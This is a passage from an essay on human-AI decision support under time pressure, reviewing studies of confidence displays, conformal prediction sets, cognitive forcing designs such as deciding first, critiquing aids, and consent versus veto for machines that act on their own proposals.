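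Spain and Bliss compare this behavior to automation bias, which seems too harsh. If three images in four contain a target and you have hardly seen this one, "target" is the sensible answer, even though it causes false alarms. A more worrying result is that the aid's reputation changed how students used its stated confidence. The researchers described the aid to some students as an advanced system and to others as an obsolete one. With poor images and a stated confidence of 50%, the first group raised false alarms 68% of the time and the second 58%.

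### When confidence doesn't improve accuracy

People can use an AI's confidence as its designer hoped and still make no better decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 crowdworkers to judge from eight facts, such as age and occupation, whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. After answering, participants could keep their answer or use the AI's. Some also saw the AI's confidence, given as the number of times out of ten it was right about similar people. These participants used the AI's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%, while those who did not see its confidence used its answer about equally often at every level.

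The confidence figures still did not significantly improve accuracy. The AI was right 75% of the time, and people working alone were right 65% of the time. The cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people, and even where the AI's confidence was low, people's own answers were no better than the AI's.

Confidence figures help most when people do better than the AI on the cases where it is unsure. Suppose an aid gives half of its answers with 90% confidence and half with 60%, and both figures are accurate. Someone who always follows it is right 75% of the time. A person who can get 70% of the less certain cases right alone should follow the aid only when it is 90% confident, which raises accuracy to 80%. For a person who gets only 55% of those cases right, the same strategy would lower accuracy to 72.5%.

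Pilots and doctors often have this kind of advantage because pilots can feel how the aircraft is handling and doctors can examine the patient. But knowing one extra fact may not be enough. When Zhang, Liao and Bellamy told participants a person's marital status but did not give it to the AI, it made no significant difference to how much participants trusted the AI.

Newer experiments also have mixed results. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI answering questions together, found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched answers, and that this effect depended substantially on the quality of the AI's explanations. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were about a quarter of a point more confident in their own decisions, on a seven-point scale, when the AI's certainty was high. Whether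 the AI's advice was correct had a smaller effect on their confidence. If the machine's certainty makes people more confident, asking them how sure they are is a poor way to check the machine.

### Building a set of possible answers

A decision aid can show how uncertain it is by giving a set of possible answers, which may contain one answer when the aid is confident and several when it isn't. Conformal prediction builds these sets so that they contain the right answer at least a chosen share of the time, called the coverage. It works with almost any model and requires only past cases with known answers that the model did not train on.

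Here is how a hospital could aim for 90% coverage with 99 past chest-pain patients:

1. **Score each past case.** Take the probability that the program gave to the true diagnosis and subtract it from 1. If the program gave the true diagnosis 70%, the score is 0.30. A high score means that the program did poorly.
2. **Find the cutoff.** Sort the 99 scores from lowest to highest. The position of the cutoff is (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90, so use the 90th score. Suppose it is 0.85.
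3. **Build the set for a new patient.** Show every diagnosis with a score of 0.85 or less, which means every diagnosis that the program gives at least 15%.

The method works if the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 old ones. The score for the new patient's true diagnosis is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. There is a 90% chance that it falls in the first 90, and whenever it does, the true diagnosis is in the set.

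| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 92% | 45% |
| Blood clot in the lung | 3% | 30% |
| Muscle strain | 4% | 17% |
| Torn aorta | 1% | 8% |
| Set shown to the doctor | Heart attack | Heart attack, blood clot, muscle strain |

Patient B's set correctly shows the doctor that the diagnosis is uncertain. But it includes muscle strain, which is harmless, and leaves out a torn aorta, which can kill within hours. This basic version of the method treats every missing answer as equally bad. A hospital could add a rule that always shows a torn aorta if its probability is above 2%. This could only raise coverage, but the sets would get longer.

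The set also doesn't show that a heart attack is much more likely than muscle strain. Hullman and colleagues note that calibrated probabilities let people weigh each risk by how bad they judge its consequences to be, while people given a set must work out for themselves how to choose among its members.

When a diagnostic aid lists a set of possible diagnoses for each patient, 90% coverage means that the sets include the true diagnosis for 90% of patients on average. It does not guarantee a 90% chance for each patient. Suppose 95 of every 100 patients have common conditions and five have rare ones. If the sets include the true diagnosis for 88 of the 95 and only two of the five, coverage is 90%, even though the sets miss the true diagnosis for most patients with rare conditions. Designers can require 90% coverage for each group separately, but this takes more data, and rare emergencies have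 the least data available.

*Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) presents a method that could certify a severe-error rate of no more than 5% for COVID-19 images and for a collection of skin images. It could not certify a rate of 1% in any of its three settings, because there were too few severe cases to do so even if the method had made no errors on them. To be 95% confident that an error rate is below 1%, a hospital needs 299 severe cases in a row without an error, compared with 59 for a rate below 5%. A hospital that sees ten such patients a year would need about 30 years to collect 299 cases.

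When a model's top answer is wrong, a set of possible answers can still include the correct one. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) tested models on cancer data and found that this happened in 79.7% of such cases. For one breast cancer patient, a set of three labels showed that the tumor's HER2 status, which affects treatment, was uncertain and required another test. A doctor with a week to order the test can use that set well, but one with two minutes may have to choose from it without further testing.

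### How people choose from a set

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial of these sets. Participants identified objects in photographs, emotions in online comments, or types of names in sentences. In the main experiment, 450 people each got a conformal set, a fixed list of three answers, or no help. The sets and the fixed lists contained the right answer about equally often, but the sets were shorter, averaging between 1.7 and 2.5 answers.

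People were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed lists on all three tasks. On the emotion task, they got 59.1% right with the sets and 55.4% with the lists. The sets did not consistently make them faster, perhaps because the time spent reading a set offset the time saved by having fewer candidates to consider.

The sets helped most when they contained only one answer. Some of the benefit may come from giving a single recommendation when the model is nearly certain, but no group in the trial saw only the model's top answer. On two of the three tasks, that answer was right more often than people using the sets were. On the emotion task, the model alone would have scored 67.2%, eight points more than they did. The trial also tested ordinary people on everyday tasks. *Risk-Sensitive Conformal Prediction for Catheter Placement Detection in Chest X-rays* (2025) lists as future work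 a randomized trial measuring radiologists' accuracy and decision time.

### Forbidding answers outside the set

If people do worse than the machine partly because they overrule it at the wrong times, a designer can stop them from overruling it. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) tested this with 2,751 people, who made more than 194,000 judgments about which of 16 categories a noisy image belonged to. The AI alone was right 84.8% of the time and people alone 76.0%. In the strict version, people had to choose from the conformal set, while in the lenient version they could also select "Other" and name a different category.

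People were more accurate in the strict version across the whole range of competitive settings. In the lenient version, they succeeded despite a bad set less often than they failed despite a good one. That comparison is a little unfair to the lenient version, because people can fail by choosing a wrong answer inside a good set, which the strict version allows too. But the strict version's higher overall accuracy doesn't depend on this comparison.

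The strict version gains accuracy by taking away the person's control exactly when the machine is wrong. If the right answer isn't in the set, the person may recognize the error and have time to correct it, but lacks the authority. When the set contains only one answer, the person has nothing to decide. If being in charge means being able to notice an error and still change the outcome, nobody using the strict version is in charge of those cases.

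Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez compare their design to aircraft systems that stop pilots from taking certain actions in normal operation. A rough calculation shows that the comparison is reasonable for ordinary cases but weaker for emergencies. Suppose that people who may choose outside the set find the right answer half the time when the set is bad, but abandon a right answer in one of every 15 good sets.

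| Per 100 cases | 90% coverage | 60% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Errors people correct by leaving a bad set | 5 | 20 |
| Errors people make by leaving a good set | 6 | 4 |
| Better version | Strict | Lenient |

The strict version performs slightly better than the alternative when the sets achieve their promised coverage, but much worse when they don't. Its designers can choose that coverage, but the sets may fall short of it in an emergency unlike the past cases.

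Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez later addressed part of this problem in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024). They developed a way to limit how often a strict set causes harm, and found a trade-off between reducing harm and improving accuracy. The limit relies on an assumption about people's choices that, they acknowledge, nobody can verify.

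The same approach has worked well in a task with a series of decisions. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played a game in which they put out one burning patch of forest at a time. An AI scored every possible move, and players could choose only moves that scored close to the best one. With the best cutoff for how close a score had to be, players did about 30% better than people playing alone and 2% better than the AI alone.

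People improved on the AI's choices by only 2%. A fire service with little time might reasonably give up that gain to act sooner, if the AI did as well with real fires as it did in the game. We can't tell that from the game, which Straitouri and colleagues call a toy.

### Confidence stated by language models

A language model can state its confidence in plain words, but a phrase such as "I'm 90% sure" is generated like the rest of its text and may not match how often the model is right. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to multiple-choice answers closely matched its accuracy before the training that turned it into an assistant, but matched it less well afterward.

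*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) tested leading models on very difficult questions, and they got most answers wrong while stating high confidence. The questions were selected because leading models had failed them, so the results probably exaggerate how overconfident those models were on ordinary questions. Much stronger models have since replaced those tested. A hospital that wants to rely on a current model's stated confidence should therefore compare it with the model's accuracy on the hospital's own cases, and repeat the comparison after each update.

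The wording of a hedge also matters. Kim and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions with help from AI-generated answers. First-person hedges, such as the one in the title, made people agree with the AI less and answer more accurately. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a review for Microsoft, point out that the first-person hedges reduced overreliance without eliminating it and may make people slower.

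*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of a model's answers when they read its standard explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

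Hedging doesn't always help, however. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research in which hedges made people less likely to accept answers but no more accurate. One would expect this if the hedges were no more common on wrong answers than on right ones. To be useful, hedges have to appear mostly on wrong answers. Suppose instead that a model is right in 80 of 100 cases and hedges every answer, so people reject an extra 10% of its answers at random. They avoid two wrong answers but also reject eight right ones.

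Marking the doubtful part of an answer may help a hurried reader more than hedging the whole answer. Passi and colleagues describe an experiment in which people used a language model to research cars. Highlighting the words that the model had generated with low probability more than doubled their accuracy, especially when the model was wrong. In a programming experiment, the same kind of highlighting gave no benefit, but highlighting the code most likely to need editing made people significantly faster. A word can have low probability because it is an unusual way to phrase something correct, so highlighting likely edits shows people more directly where to work.

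### Confidence in unfamiliar cases

Calibration comes from past cases, so it can fail in an emergency unlike any of them. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) tested this with images they had distorted with effects such as blur, snow and frost. Nearly 600 people each labeled 16 images, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. The table shows how often people were right on the hardest distorted images, grouped by how many labels the conformal sets contained.

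| | Sets averaging 30 labels | Sets averaging 91 labels |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 23.6% | 52.2% |
| Top answer with its confidence | 16.9% | 40.9% |
| Top ten answers with their confidence | 36.3% | 30.1% |
| Conformal set | 45.1% | 51.1% |

People who saw a single AI answer did worse than people who had no AI. The AI's top answer was wrong for every image in the first column and for nine of the ten in the second, and the confidence figure beside it was not enough to protect people from these errors. Conformal sets worked better because they grew as the images became harder. They contained the right label for 90% of these images, but people often failed to find it. With 91 labels to read, people did about as well as those who had only the picture.

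On distorted images that were still easy for the AI, people did worse with the sets, getting 79.5% right compared with 89.6% with the single answer. An aid could show one answer in familiar cases and withhold its advice in strange ones, as Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues suggest for some hard images, but it would first have to detect which cases are strange.

The AI that labeled blurred photographs always had the right label among its 1,000 options, but a program used in a real emergency may not. A program limited to four causes of chest pain will divide its confidence among those four even if the patient has inhaled a toxic gas. A set containing all four would at least look odd to a doctor, but the program could just as easily give one of them 95% confidence.

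### Reading a probability in time

A high confidence figure can also discourage people from checking. In the chest-pain example, the program gave 200 patients a diagnosis with 90% confidence. Doctors who didn't check these diagnoses would expect to miss 20 errors but would actually miss 36, about a quarter of all the program's errors. Without a confidence figure, they might have spread their checks more evenly and caught some of them. If the figure were calibrated, skipping those checks could be a good use of scarce time, but doctors would still miss 20 errors.

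Few of these experiments tested whether people can use confidence against a deadline.

| Study | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| McGuirl and Sarter | Limited by the approach itself, as pilots had to respond in flight |
| Spain and Bliss | One second to see each image |
| Zhang, Liao and Bellamy | A minimum of 10 seconds before answering |
| Cresswell and colleagues | No limit on answers, but object photographs disappeared after 0.22 seconds |
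| Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues | No stated limit, with an average of about 75 seconds per image |
| Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez | No stated limit |
| Straitouri and colleagues (forest fire game) | No stated limit |

Rastogi and colleagues controlled the time for each decision in their experiment. People became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from the AI, and a label marking the AI's confidence as low recovered only about a quarter of the lost accuracy.

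Working out what a probability means for the decision may take longer than reading it. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support for medical emergencies, notes that emergency staff often rely on mental shortcuts because they have little time, incomplete information and many decisions to make. They may also not need much of the detail in a confidence figure. In the fast ambulance emergency described earlier, a check was worth the delay only if the chance of error exceeded 42%, so 70% and 90% confidence both meant accepting the advice. A mark that appears only when confidence falls below 58% would have been quicker to read and just as useful.

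People can also learn to read a display before they need it. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), experts who tried a prototype were confused at first but became more comfortable with repeated use. One felt "a little more confident" by the third time. Scheduling staff isn't an emergency, and feeling confident isn't the same as deciding well, but these results suggest that nobody should first see a confidence display during a crisis.

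Weather forecasting provides the best evidence that people can use probabilities in practical decisions. In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012), participants played the manager of a road maintenance company and decided whether to pay for salting the roads or risk a penalty if the roads froze. Participants who saw the forecast's uncertainty as well as the predicted temperature made better decisions and trusted the forecast more than those who saw only the temperature. When the forecasts became less accurate, participants who saw only the temperature grew reluctant to act, and showing the uncertainty reduced this effect.

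Probabilities are useful because the right action depends on costs that the forecaster may not know. If salting costs $1,000 and an untreated icy road costs $6,000, salting is worthwhile whenever the chance of ice is above 17%. If the chance is 30%, a forecast of "probably no ice" would lead many managers to leave the roads untreated when they should salt them. Given the same 30% forecast, a company that faces smaller penalties for icy roads could correctly decide not to salt.

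But road managers have advantages that dispatchers lack. They can decide hours before the roads freeze, their costs are fairly clear, and they find out the next morning whether the forecast was right. Forecasters also get enough ordinary nights to check their calibration.

A dispatch center could gain some of these advantages by doing the calculation in advance. It might decide that any call with more than a 30% chance of cardiac arrest gets a physician immediately, and show dispatchers only whether a call is above that threshold. The display would then work much like a command, but people with time to think would have decided how much uncertainty to accept.

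## Asking for the person's own judgment first

A dispatcher who sees that a call is above the threshold has the machine's answer before forming their own. A decide-first design asks for the dispatcher's judgment before showing the machine's. It is a type of cognitive forcing, a family of designs that make people stop and think at the moment of decision. The idea comes from medicine, where a doctor may have to complete a checklist, pause before settling on a diagnosis, or rule out an alternative. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites studies of diagnosis in which such steps worked better than teaching doctors about bias in advance.

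### What each design interrupts

Cognitive forcing designs differ in which shortcut they block and in how much time they take.

| Design | What the person does | What it interrupts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide first | Records an answer, then sees the advice | Starting from the machine's answer | The time needed for an unaided decision |
| Wait | Looks at the case until the advice appears | Accepting advice before looking at the case | A fixed delay, even in easy cases |
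| On demand | Clicks to see the advice | Reading the advice out of habit | Some people never click |
| Partial explanation | Works out the missing part of the machine's reasoning | Treating an explanation as a sign of quality without reading it | Extra work after the advice appears |

A partial explanation leaves the machine's answer on the screen, so it doesn't stop people from anchoring on that answer. The other three designs give people a chance to form their own view, but a hurried person can waste that chance by entering a careless first answer or looking away during the wait.

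### Less overreliance, same accuracy

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared three of these designs with two ordinary ones. They showed 199 crowdworkers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavor. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Otherwise, it failed to detect that ingredient and suggested replacing a different one.

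Both ordinary designs showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one added a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. Of the three forcing designs, one required people to answer first, one imposed a 30-second wait, and one hid the suggestion behind a button. The table shows how well people picked the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
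| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |
| Right overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, but people with no AI still did much better on the cases the AI got wrong. For the complete decision, which included choosing a replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

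Overall accuracy hardly changed, probably because people made less use of good advice. The figures in the table imply that when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time with the ordinary designs and 67% with the forcing designs. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so this five-point loss canceled most of the 19-point gain on the AI's mistakes.

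The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show whether committing to an answer matters more than just having time before seeing the AI's answer.

People did best on the cases the AI got wrong when they used the designs they liked and trusted least, though the average differences in ratings were small. On a five-point scale, people rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 compared with 2.64), but trust, willingness to use the system and mental effort did not differ significantly.

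The benefits seemed larger for people who enjoy thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Forcing cut overreliance from 77% to 57% among participants in the upper half on this trait. In the lower half, overreliance fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. This difference in significance is only weak evidence that the effect differed between the groups. The upper half also gave the forcing designs lower ratings for trust and willingness to use them, while the lower half's ratings did not change significantly.

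The psychologist Giuseppe Riva argued in *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* (Communications of the ACM) that people in medicine or law may tolerate more friction than they would as consumers, while people making routine decisions usually abandon systems that demand mental effort. A dispatcher can't abandon the official software, but could avoid the effort of making a first judgment by typing the same answer for every call.

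### Deciding first against the clock

Participants in the meal experiment had no deadline. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, by Siddharth Swaroop, Buçinca and two colleagues at Harvard, is the most direct test of whether deciding first still helps when people must hurry.

Participants prescribed medicine to sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own rules for which symptoms called for which medicine. Some rules had two steps, in which the observed symptoms implied another symptom that pointed to a medicine. More than one medicine could be correct, but the best one accounted for more of the symptoms and earned 1 point. Any other correct medicine earned half a point, and a wrong one earned nothing.

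The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%, for an average score of 0.70. It also showed the implied symptom behind its recommendation, which made the advice fairly easy to check. The researchers counted people as overreliant when they gave the same wrong or inferior answer as the AI.

People under time pressure saw one clock for the whole session and another that counted down from 60 seconds for each puzzle. The second clock turned orange, then red, then went negative, but people could still answer. Those who decided before seeing the advice got another 20 seconds on the clock to reconsider once they saw it.

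| | First experiment: score | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance | Second experiment: score | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no clocks | 0.58 | 63 | | 0.66 | 86 | |
| No AI, clocks | 0.59 | 41 | | 0.51 | 44 | |
| Advice first, no clocks | 0.74 | 48 | 51% | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
| Advice first, clocks | 0.72 | 39 | 56% | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Decide first, no clocks | 0.75 | 65 | 37% | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
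| Decide first, clocks | 0.75 | 56 | 42% | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without clocks. Overreliance was five points higher with the clocks whether people decided first or saw the advice first, but the increase in the advice-first design could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). Deciding first took about 17 seconds longer per puzzle, with or without the clocks.

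Because the blocks alternated, people who had worked against the clocks kept working quickly after the clocks disappeared, so the blocks without clocks were not a clean comparison. If the same thing happens at work, people could carry habits from a busy hour into a quiet one.

In the second experiment, 316 people each worked for 20 minutes, either with clocks or without them. This time, the clocks significantly increased overreliance among people who saw the advice first, from 41% to 59% (p = 0.008). With the clocks, people who decided first overrelied significantly less than people who saw the advice first, but they took 14 seconds longer per puzzle, and the two groups' scores did not differ significantly. Without the clocks, the two designs were similar in overreliance, time per puzzle and score.

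Deciding first therefore made people less likely to follow bad advice under time pressure, but it did not clearly improve their decisions. The 15-point gap in overreliance applied only to the 40% of puzzles where the AI missed the best medicine, so it affected about six in every 100 puzzles overall. In roughly half of those, the AI's answer still earned half a point. Even if everyone who resisted the bad advice had found the best medicine, the average score would have risen by only about 0.045, and the actual difference was 0.02.

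Swaroop and colleagues concluded that, under time pressure, showing the advice first gave the better trade-off between accuracy and time. By a rough calculation, a person who sees the advice first, at 41 seconds per puzzle, finishes about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes and earns 21.7 points. A person who gives their own judgment first, at 55 seconds per puzzle, finishes about 22 and earns 16.6. Without time pressure, people earn about 12 points in 20 minutes with either design.

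This calculation suits a job with a long queue, where treating one patient sooner makes room for another. It also counts a wrong medicine as no worse than no medicine. If wrong treatments do serious harm, treating more patients with the faster design is less of an advantage, because about a quarter of the possible points are still lost.

For a single patient, the choice depends on how much a 14-second delay lowers the chance of survival. In the fast ambulance emergency described earlier, that chance fell by 5 percentage points per minute, so the delay would reduce it by about 1.2 points. Even if deciding first did prevent two wrong choices of hospital per 100 patients, each of which would lower survival by 20 points, the average gain would be only 0.4 points per patient. In the slow emergency, the chance of survival fell by 0.1 points per minute, so the delay would make almost no difference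 and deciding first would be worthwhile.

Deciding first may help more than the puzzle results suggest. People had to work through unfamiliar rules to solve the puzzles, so they may already have been thinking carefully, and a forcing design would then help less. Experts who recognize a situation immediately may benefit more from recording that impression first, and they may need much less than 14 seconds.

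### Forcing people to examine the machine's reasoning

People can also do the extra thinking after the advice appears. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested partial explanations in two experiments. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone received a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none.

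Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations worked better. This is a problem for the theory behind the design, which was that people would think harder if they had to fill a gap in the explanation. Full explanations may have worked better because they made mistakes easier to spot, as the highlighted routes did in the hardest mazes that Vasconcelos and colleagues tested. A person in a hurry would probably also do better with an explanation they can check quickly than with one they have to complete first.

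Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied forcing designs for a newer kind of advice, the plan an AI writes before carrying out a longer task. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analyzing product reviews or summarizing a news article, each with an AI's plan and draft. Three plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

Before giving their final assessment, some participants had to identify an assumption behind at least one step of the plan. Others had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group only clicked a button to proceed.

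People who looked for assumptions overrelied least, and people who considered a failed step overrelied most. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the control group. Doing both exercises was no better than looking for assumptions alone, although participants rated the combination as most helpful. One interviewee said that the question about a failed step "interrupted my thought process," which suggests that an added exercise can interfere with the checking it is meant to encourage.

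The evidence for the assumptions exercise is also inconsistent. In the simple comparison, people who did it gave the most accurate feedback on the AI's work. In a statistical model that accounted for differences between people and tasks, they had lower odds of giving accurate feedback than the control group (odds ratio 0.45, p = 0.002). Ghosh and colleagues describe the exercise as the most effective at reducing overreliance, but these results don't show that it works better than a plain button.

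All participants read the plan and rated how ready it was before they did any exercise. This is late to make people think, because the AI has already shaped their first impression. This timing may be unavoidable with a long plan, since few people could write their own version first and still save time.

### Choosing the design by person and case

If deciding first is too slow to use everywhere, an aid could require it only from the people and in the cases where it helps most. In the second alien experiment, how often people followed bad advice in the first ten minutes predicted whether they would do so in the next ten. Swaroop and colleagues therefore separated participants who often followed bad advice from everyone else. They analyzed those who worked under time pressure with a random mix of no advice, advice first and deciding first.

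On hard puzzles, participants who often followed the advice scored 55% when they saw it first and 70% when they decided first. On easy puzzles, they scored about the same either way but were faster when they saw the advice first. The other participants gained little accuracy from deciding first, and on hard puzzles it only slowed them down. This was an exploratory analysis of a fraction of the participants, but it suggests asking people to decide first only if they tend to accept bad advice, and only in hard cases.

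A dispatch center could plant errors in training exercises to identify dispatchers who often follow the software's advice, and could treat the software's low confidence as a sign of a hard case. But varying the help can change how people use it. Without time pressure, people who received advice first on only some puzzles overrelied on it more than people who received it first on every puzzle. This difference disappeared under time pressure, perhaps because hurried people were already relying on the advice so much.

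A program can also learn from data which kind of help to give. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) first had 142 people choose which of two sets of exercises suited a fictional person. Participants received no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button they could press to see both. The researchers then sorted the situations into 64 types, using features such as the participant's need for cognition, how well they had done so far, and whether the AI was right. To maximize accuracy, the program picked the kind of help that had led to the most correct answers in each type.

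In tests with 316 and then 964 new participants, people who got help according to the program's rule made more accurate choices than people who always saw a recommendation with an explanation. Some groups did better than the AI alone. In the larger test, for example, people with low need for cognition got 77% right, compared with 73% for the AI.

These results are too optimistic for real use because the program had access to whether the AI was wrong, so it could withhold bad advice, and often did. An aid with that information could simply give a different answer. A real system would have to rely on an estimate of its own uncertainty, and the experiments don't show how much of the benefit would remain.

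A weakness of advice on demand is that some people rarely look at it. Among the first 142 people, those with high need for cognition clicked to see the advice 52% of the time, but those with low need for cognition did so only 21% of the time. For the second group, putting the advice behind a button came close to removing it. That prevents overreliance on the AI when it is wrong, but people also miss its correct answers. A dispatcher with six calls waiting may be even less inclined to click.

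### Commenting after the person has acted

A critiquing system, the approach that Guerlain and colleagues evaluated in 1999, comments only after the person has acted. A paramedic might choose a hospital and hear nothing more unless the software finds a problem, such as a closed emergency department. In an ordinary decide-first design, the paramedic would see a recommendation every time, even when it matched their choice.

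This could save a lot of time. Suppose the software flags one choice in five, and each warning takes 15 seconds to consider. That adds an average of three seconds per decision, and no time when the person and the software agree. But people may come to treat the absence of a warning as approval. If the software has no record that the hospital has closed, a paramedic who would otherwise have called ahead might be reassured and not call. The warning also has to appear while the person can still change course, which is easy with a choice of hospital but impossible with a drug that the paramedic has already injected.

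*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes a related design called evaluative AI. The person names a possible answer, and the machine gives evidence for and against it without recommending anything. In a prototype for diagnosing skin lesions, the software narrows seven possible conditions to three. A doctor who considers basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, sees that the lesion's location, color, scarring and occasional bleeding support this diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of color count against it. The doctor can then look at the evidence for another condition.

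Miller cites a study of trainee anesthesiologists in which those who fixated on one explanation did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every possibility did little better. The best decisions came from trainees who quickly settled on an explanation and then looked for evidence against it. Like Klein's research, the study supports aids that help experts test their own ideas.

Building on people's own ideas also has a drawback. Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI help me think but for myself*, had people make investment decisions with two kinds of AI. One built on the reasons people gave for their choice, and the other recommended a choice. The first fit better with people's thinking and led to slightly better outcomes, but the second gave them more new insights with less mental effort. A person whose first idea is badly wrong may need a new insight more than comments on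 that idea.

Miller recommends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions where people have time to explore, and doubts that it would reduce their mental workload. A doctor examining a skin lesion can compare three conditions, but an emergency doctor with one minute to decide may have time to test only one.

### Help during the first judgment

Miller mainly objects that existing forcing designs delay the recommendation without helping people consider alternatives. In a decide-first design, people do the hardest part of the work alone, and they may do it badly under time pressure. In the second alien experiment, people without AI scored 0.66 with no clock and 0.51 with one. The first experiment showed no such drop, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

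A poor first answer does less damage if people are willing to change it. Those who decided first in the second experiment still had a final score of 0.76 under time pressure, far above the 0.51 of people with no AI, so most of them must have used the advice to correct their mistakes. People may not do this as readily in other tasks. In Haduong and Smith's hotel-review experiment, the timer made such corrections less common among people who saw explanations, perhaps because a fake review is harder to verify than the alien advice was.

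An aid could show people facts while they think and withhold only its recommendation, but the facts need careful selection. In the larger exercise experiment, people with low need for cognition overrelied on the AI more when they saw only its explanation than when they also saw its recommendation. The explanation named an advantage of the option the AI favored, so it suggested an answer. A table that gives the same kinds of facts about every option would be less likely to suggest one.

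People can also make the first judgment before the emergency, as many of the pilots who received both hints and recommendations did in the flight simulator. At the start of a shift, an ambulance crew could record where it would take a patient with a stroke, a heart attack or severe burns. When a call came in, the software would highlight its recommendation only if it differed from the crew's plan. The crew would have an independent answer to compare with the software's, and wouldn't need to take time during the emergency to produce it.

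The forcing experiments did not test this arrangement. A crew can't plan for every emergency, and a plan made in the morning may be out of date by the afternoon. The plan is also no longer independent if the crew copies the software's suggestions at the start of the shift. Recording a reason with each choice would help with outdated plans. With a note such as "Nearest hospital that can treat a stroke, unless its scanner is down," a hurried paramedic would know which fact to check before following either the plan or the software.

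## Requiring confirmation before the machine acts

A paramedic who distrusts the software's choice of hospital can drive to a different one. Other machines can carry out their own proposals, so their designers must decide what happens when the person doesn't respond. A confirmation step, which engineers often call management by consent, makes the machine wait for approval. A veto window, often called management by exception, lets the machine act unless someone objects in time.

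### When nobody responds in time

Each design fails differently when the person is absent, overloaded or late.

| | Acts only with consent | Acts unless vetoed |
|---|---|---|
| Person absent | Right actions don't happen | Wrong actions go ahead |
| Person overloaded | Proposals pile up, or the person approves them unread | Countdowns run out unread |
| Person late | Approval comes when the action no longer helps | The objection comes after the damage has started |

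For proposals that get no response, consent loses the benefit of the right ones and veto lets the wrong ones through. If *q* is the share of proposals that are wrong, veto does less harm when

*q* × (harm of a wrong action) < (1 − *q*) × (harm of missing a right action).

Consent is the better choice only if a wrong action is more than 199 times as harmful as a missed one when one proposal in 200 is wrong, or more than nine times as harmful when one in ten is wrong. If people fail to respond equally often under both designs, the failure rate affects how much the choice matters but not which design is better.

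The calculation doesn't cover people who respond without looking. If someone approves every proposal unread, the machine in effect acts automatically after a short delay, and the two designs do about equally badly on wrong proposals.

Intervening late is a particular problem when the person supervises a continuing process. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, had air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers work through invented incidents in a future system where aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only when necessary. Controllers found it hard to justify stepping in early, because doing so would slow traffic and add to their own work. If they waited, they had to take over in the middle of a situation that might be getting worse. Software that flagged when to step in didn't remove the problem, because it typically did so too early or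 too late.

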